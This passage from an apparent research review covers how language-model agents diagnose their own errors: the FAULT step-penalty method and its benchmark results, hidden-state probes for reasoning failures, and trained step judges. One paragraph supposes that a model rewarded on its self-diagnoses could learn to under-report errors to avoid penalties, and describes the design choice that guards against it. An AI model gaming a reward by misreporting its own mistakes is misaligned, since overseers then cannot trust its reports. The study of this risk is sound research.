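2. It reads each finished attempt, together with the outcome, and records the errors with quotations as evidence.
3. A program checks the quotations.
4. Each type of error has a price, and the sum of the prices divided by the number of steps determines the attempt's total penalty.
5. The steps containing the errors share that penalty in proportion to the prices.

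For example, suppose a 20-step attempt has an error with a weight of 1 at step 5 and one with a weight of 0.25 at step 12. Step 5 receives 80% of the penalty, step 12 receives 20%, and the other steps receive none. A cap keeps the total penalty smaller than the difference in reward between success and failure, so a success with errors still scores higher than a failure.

The prices come from final outcomes. FAULT compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which prevents difficult tasks from making every error look costly. With one success, one failure and one type of error, the statistical model is

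P(attempt 1 is the success) = e^(βx₁) / (e^(βx₁) + e^(βx₂))

where x₁ and x₂ are the errors per step in the two attempts. If β is −10 and the rates are 0.05 and 0.15, the attempt with fewer errors is the success with a probability of 73%. Fitting β to many attempts shows how closely each type of error goes with failure. The type with the most negative β gets a price of 1, and types that don't go with failure cost nothing.

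A strong association between an error and failure doesn't prove that the error causes failure. For example, agents may repeat searches mostly after an earlier decision has already ruined the attempt, in which case repeated searches would be associated with failure even if they didn't cause it.

Training does not apply the reward gradient to the diagnosis itself. If it did, the model could learn to avoid penalties by reporting fewer errors. The same weights produce the actions and the diagnoses, so training on actions could still change the diagnoses. In the one run that Zhu and colleagues checked, the diagnoses did not obviously get worse. The fraction of teacher-identified errors that the model also found rose from 0.66 to 0.71, and the fraction of the model's reports that fitted none of the agreed error types fell from 0.32 to 0.16.

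On the household tasks of ALFWorld, FAULT got a usable signal from 95% of groups, compared with 72% for GiGPO and 41% for GRPO. These figures measure how often the penalties differ, whether or not they are right. To check accuracy, Zhu and colleagues compared the penalties in 300 failed attempts with the step a separate model marked as the decisive error in each, as they had for GRPO. They scored each method by averaging 1 divided by the marked step's penalty rank, allowing for an error of one step. FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random ranking 0.266. FAULT's largest penalty fell exactly on the marked step in 82 attempts and GiGPO's in 21, so FAULT still missed it in nearly three-quarters of attempts.

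These are the main results for a 4-billion-parameter model. SEED is another method that learns from written analyses of finished attempts.

| Training | ALFWorld (up to 30 steps) | WebShop score (up to 15) | Search questions (up to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3 | 67.8 | 39.7 |
| GRPO after diagnosis training | 71.6 | 82.2 | 45.7 |
| GiGPO after diagnosis training | 80.6 | 83.5 | 46.5 |
| SEED | 84.3 | 86.2 | 44.4 |
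| FAULT | 91.0 | 88.5 | 43.8 |

Learning to write diagnoses raised GRPO's score on ALFWorld by 22 points before any step penalties were added, which accounts for more than half of FAULT's lead over plain GRPO. This first stage relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model didn't learn to diagnose itself entirely on its own. With the penalties, FAULT scored 10 points higher than GiGPO trained from the same starting point. FAULT also led on WebShop, a simulated online shop, though it trained on a graded score that the other methods didn't use. But SEED completed more purchases that met every requirement (74.2% against FAULT's 71.5%).

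On the search questions, FAULT scored 1.9 and 2.7 points lower than the two controls that had the same diagnosis training. Zhu and colleagues point out that these attempts have at most four steps, so the final reward already comes soon after any error. This fits the earlier calculation for a two-step chain, where each step is wrong in about half of failures.

The model's first diagnoses were also rather inaccurate, placing the main error within two steps of the teacher's choice only 48% of the time, below Zhu and colleagues' 60% standard. SRPO improved training even though its choices were imperfect too, so a rough diagnosis can evidently still help.

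### Missing an error for the reason one made it

A model checking its own work may miss a mistake for the same reason it made the mistake. If it has wrongly learned that Peru uses the peso, rereading its answer won't reveal the error. Results from *RiddleBench* and *Self-Correction Bench* are consistent with this. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had two small models revise only the wrong answers, and accuracy rose by just one percentage point.

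The reply is that checking an attempt whose outcome is known is easier than solving the problem. A wrong answer means that at least one step is wrong. In the ten-step chain where each step is right 95% of the time, a failure raises the probability that any given step is wrong from 5% to 12.5%. A reference solution or a failed unit test narrows the search further.

Whether a model can find its own mistake by repeating a step depends on the type of error. If it gets a calculation right 95% of the time, repeating the calculation will usually expose a slip, but repeating a step that rests on a false belief will usually reproduce the mistake. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of how common each type is. They sampled continuations from many points in failed attempts at hard mathematics problems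 by two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

In more than half of the failures, the estimated chance of success never rose above 10%. The next largest group began with a better chance but permanently lost it at some step. The smallest group still had a reasonable chance at the last point tested. Resets can help a lot in the second and third groups but little in the first, where a new attempt would almost certainly fail too.

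InT's problems belong to that first group, which explains why the reference helped so much. A model can diagnose its own failures without outside help when it could have done the faulty step correctly.

### Signals of error inside the model

A model's hidden states sometimes indicate an error before the answer appears. Yuan and colleagues trained a simple probe to predict from these states whether a reasoning chain would end in a wrong answer. On new problems, the probe scored between 0.72 and 0.96, depending on the model. The score is the probability that the probe rates a random wrong chain as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

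For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the states after the first step alone gave a score of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given the text of that step. The models' expressed confidence was almost as high for wrong chains (4.55 out of 5) as for right ones (4.87).

Such a probe may be detecting hard problems rather than errors. To test this, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong chains for the same problem, and in most models the probe still gave the wrong chains a higher chance of being wrong. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, examined this more closely in a small looped model that solved logic puzzles. A probe limited to the first 48 tokens, before the model had stated an answer, scored 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens.

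On a second set of puzzles, that confidence combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe. But when a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle were compared, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. A language model that read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the information was also in the text. On school mathematics, this comparison was inconclusive.

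Using these signals to improve answers has proved difficult. Yuan and colleagues tried shifting hidden states in the direction the probe associated with success, copying states from correct chains into incorrect ones, and having the model revise suspect answers. None of these methods helped much, and copying states often made the output incoherent. Choosing the least suspect of 12 answers gave 62% accuracy for the smaller model, while a majority vote gave 75%. Kirin's attempts to improve the model's output also failed, but the probe helped the model decide when not to answer. When it withheld the most doubtful 30% of answers, accuracy on the rest rose by 4.2 points.

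Locating the error with probes is harder still. Subhnil and colleagues trained several probes to find the step at which a chain lost its chance of success. No single probe did better than a rule that picked a step near the end based only on the chain's length. In the larger model, a probe for wrong answers also missed 81% of the chains that one step had ruined. The correct answer may still be recoverable from such chains. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites work by Mehrafarin and colleagues, who obtained correct answers by copying hidden states out of chains that had ended in wrong answers.

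Training a model to act on its own judgement has worked better. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a small set of trainable weights that let a model judge its own steps. After writing each step, the model either accepts it or rejects it and writes another from the same prefix. A limit on rejections reduces the extra computation.

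Training the judge required examples of bad steps, which were hard to identify. In one chain of reasoning, the probability of success fell from 89% to 19%, but no single step lowered it enough to distinguish the drop from random variation. Each step lowered it by about 5 percentage points on average, and detecting a change that small takes about 1,600 continuations sampled from before the step and another 1,600 from after it. Some failures may therefore have no single faulty step.

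Xiong and colleagues got around this by comparing each prefix with the start of the problem instead of with the previous step. They labelled a step as bad if it was the first at which the chance of success had clearly fallen below a set fraction of its starting value. They left later steps unlabelled, since those may only have inherited the damage. After learning from these labels, the judge trained further on final answers. These are the average scores on five sets of competition mathematics problems:

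| Model | One attempt | Random rejection | Trained judge | Majority vote of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 54.5% | 64.6% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 20.9% | 30.5% | 30.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 60.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |

The trained judge used 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens as a single attempt, while the majority vote used seven to eight times as many. Rejecting steps at random did worse with all three models, so the gains came mainly from which steps the judge rejected and not just from the extra attempts.
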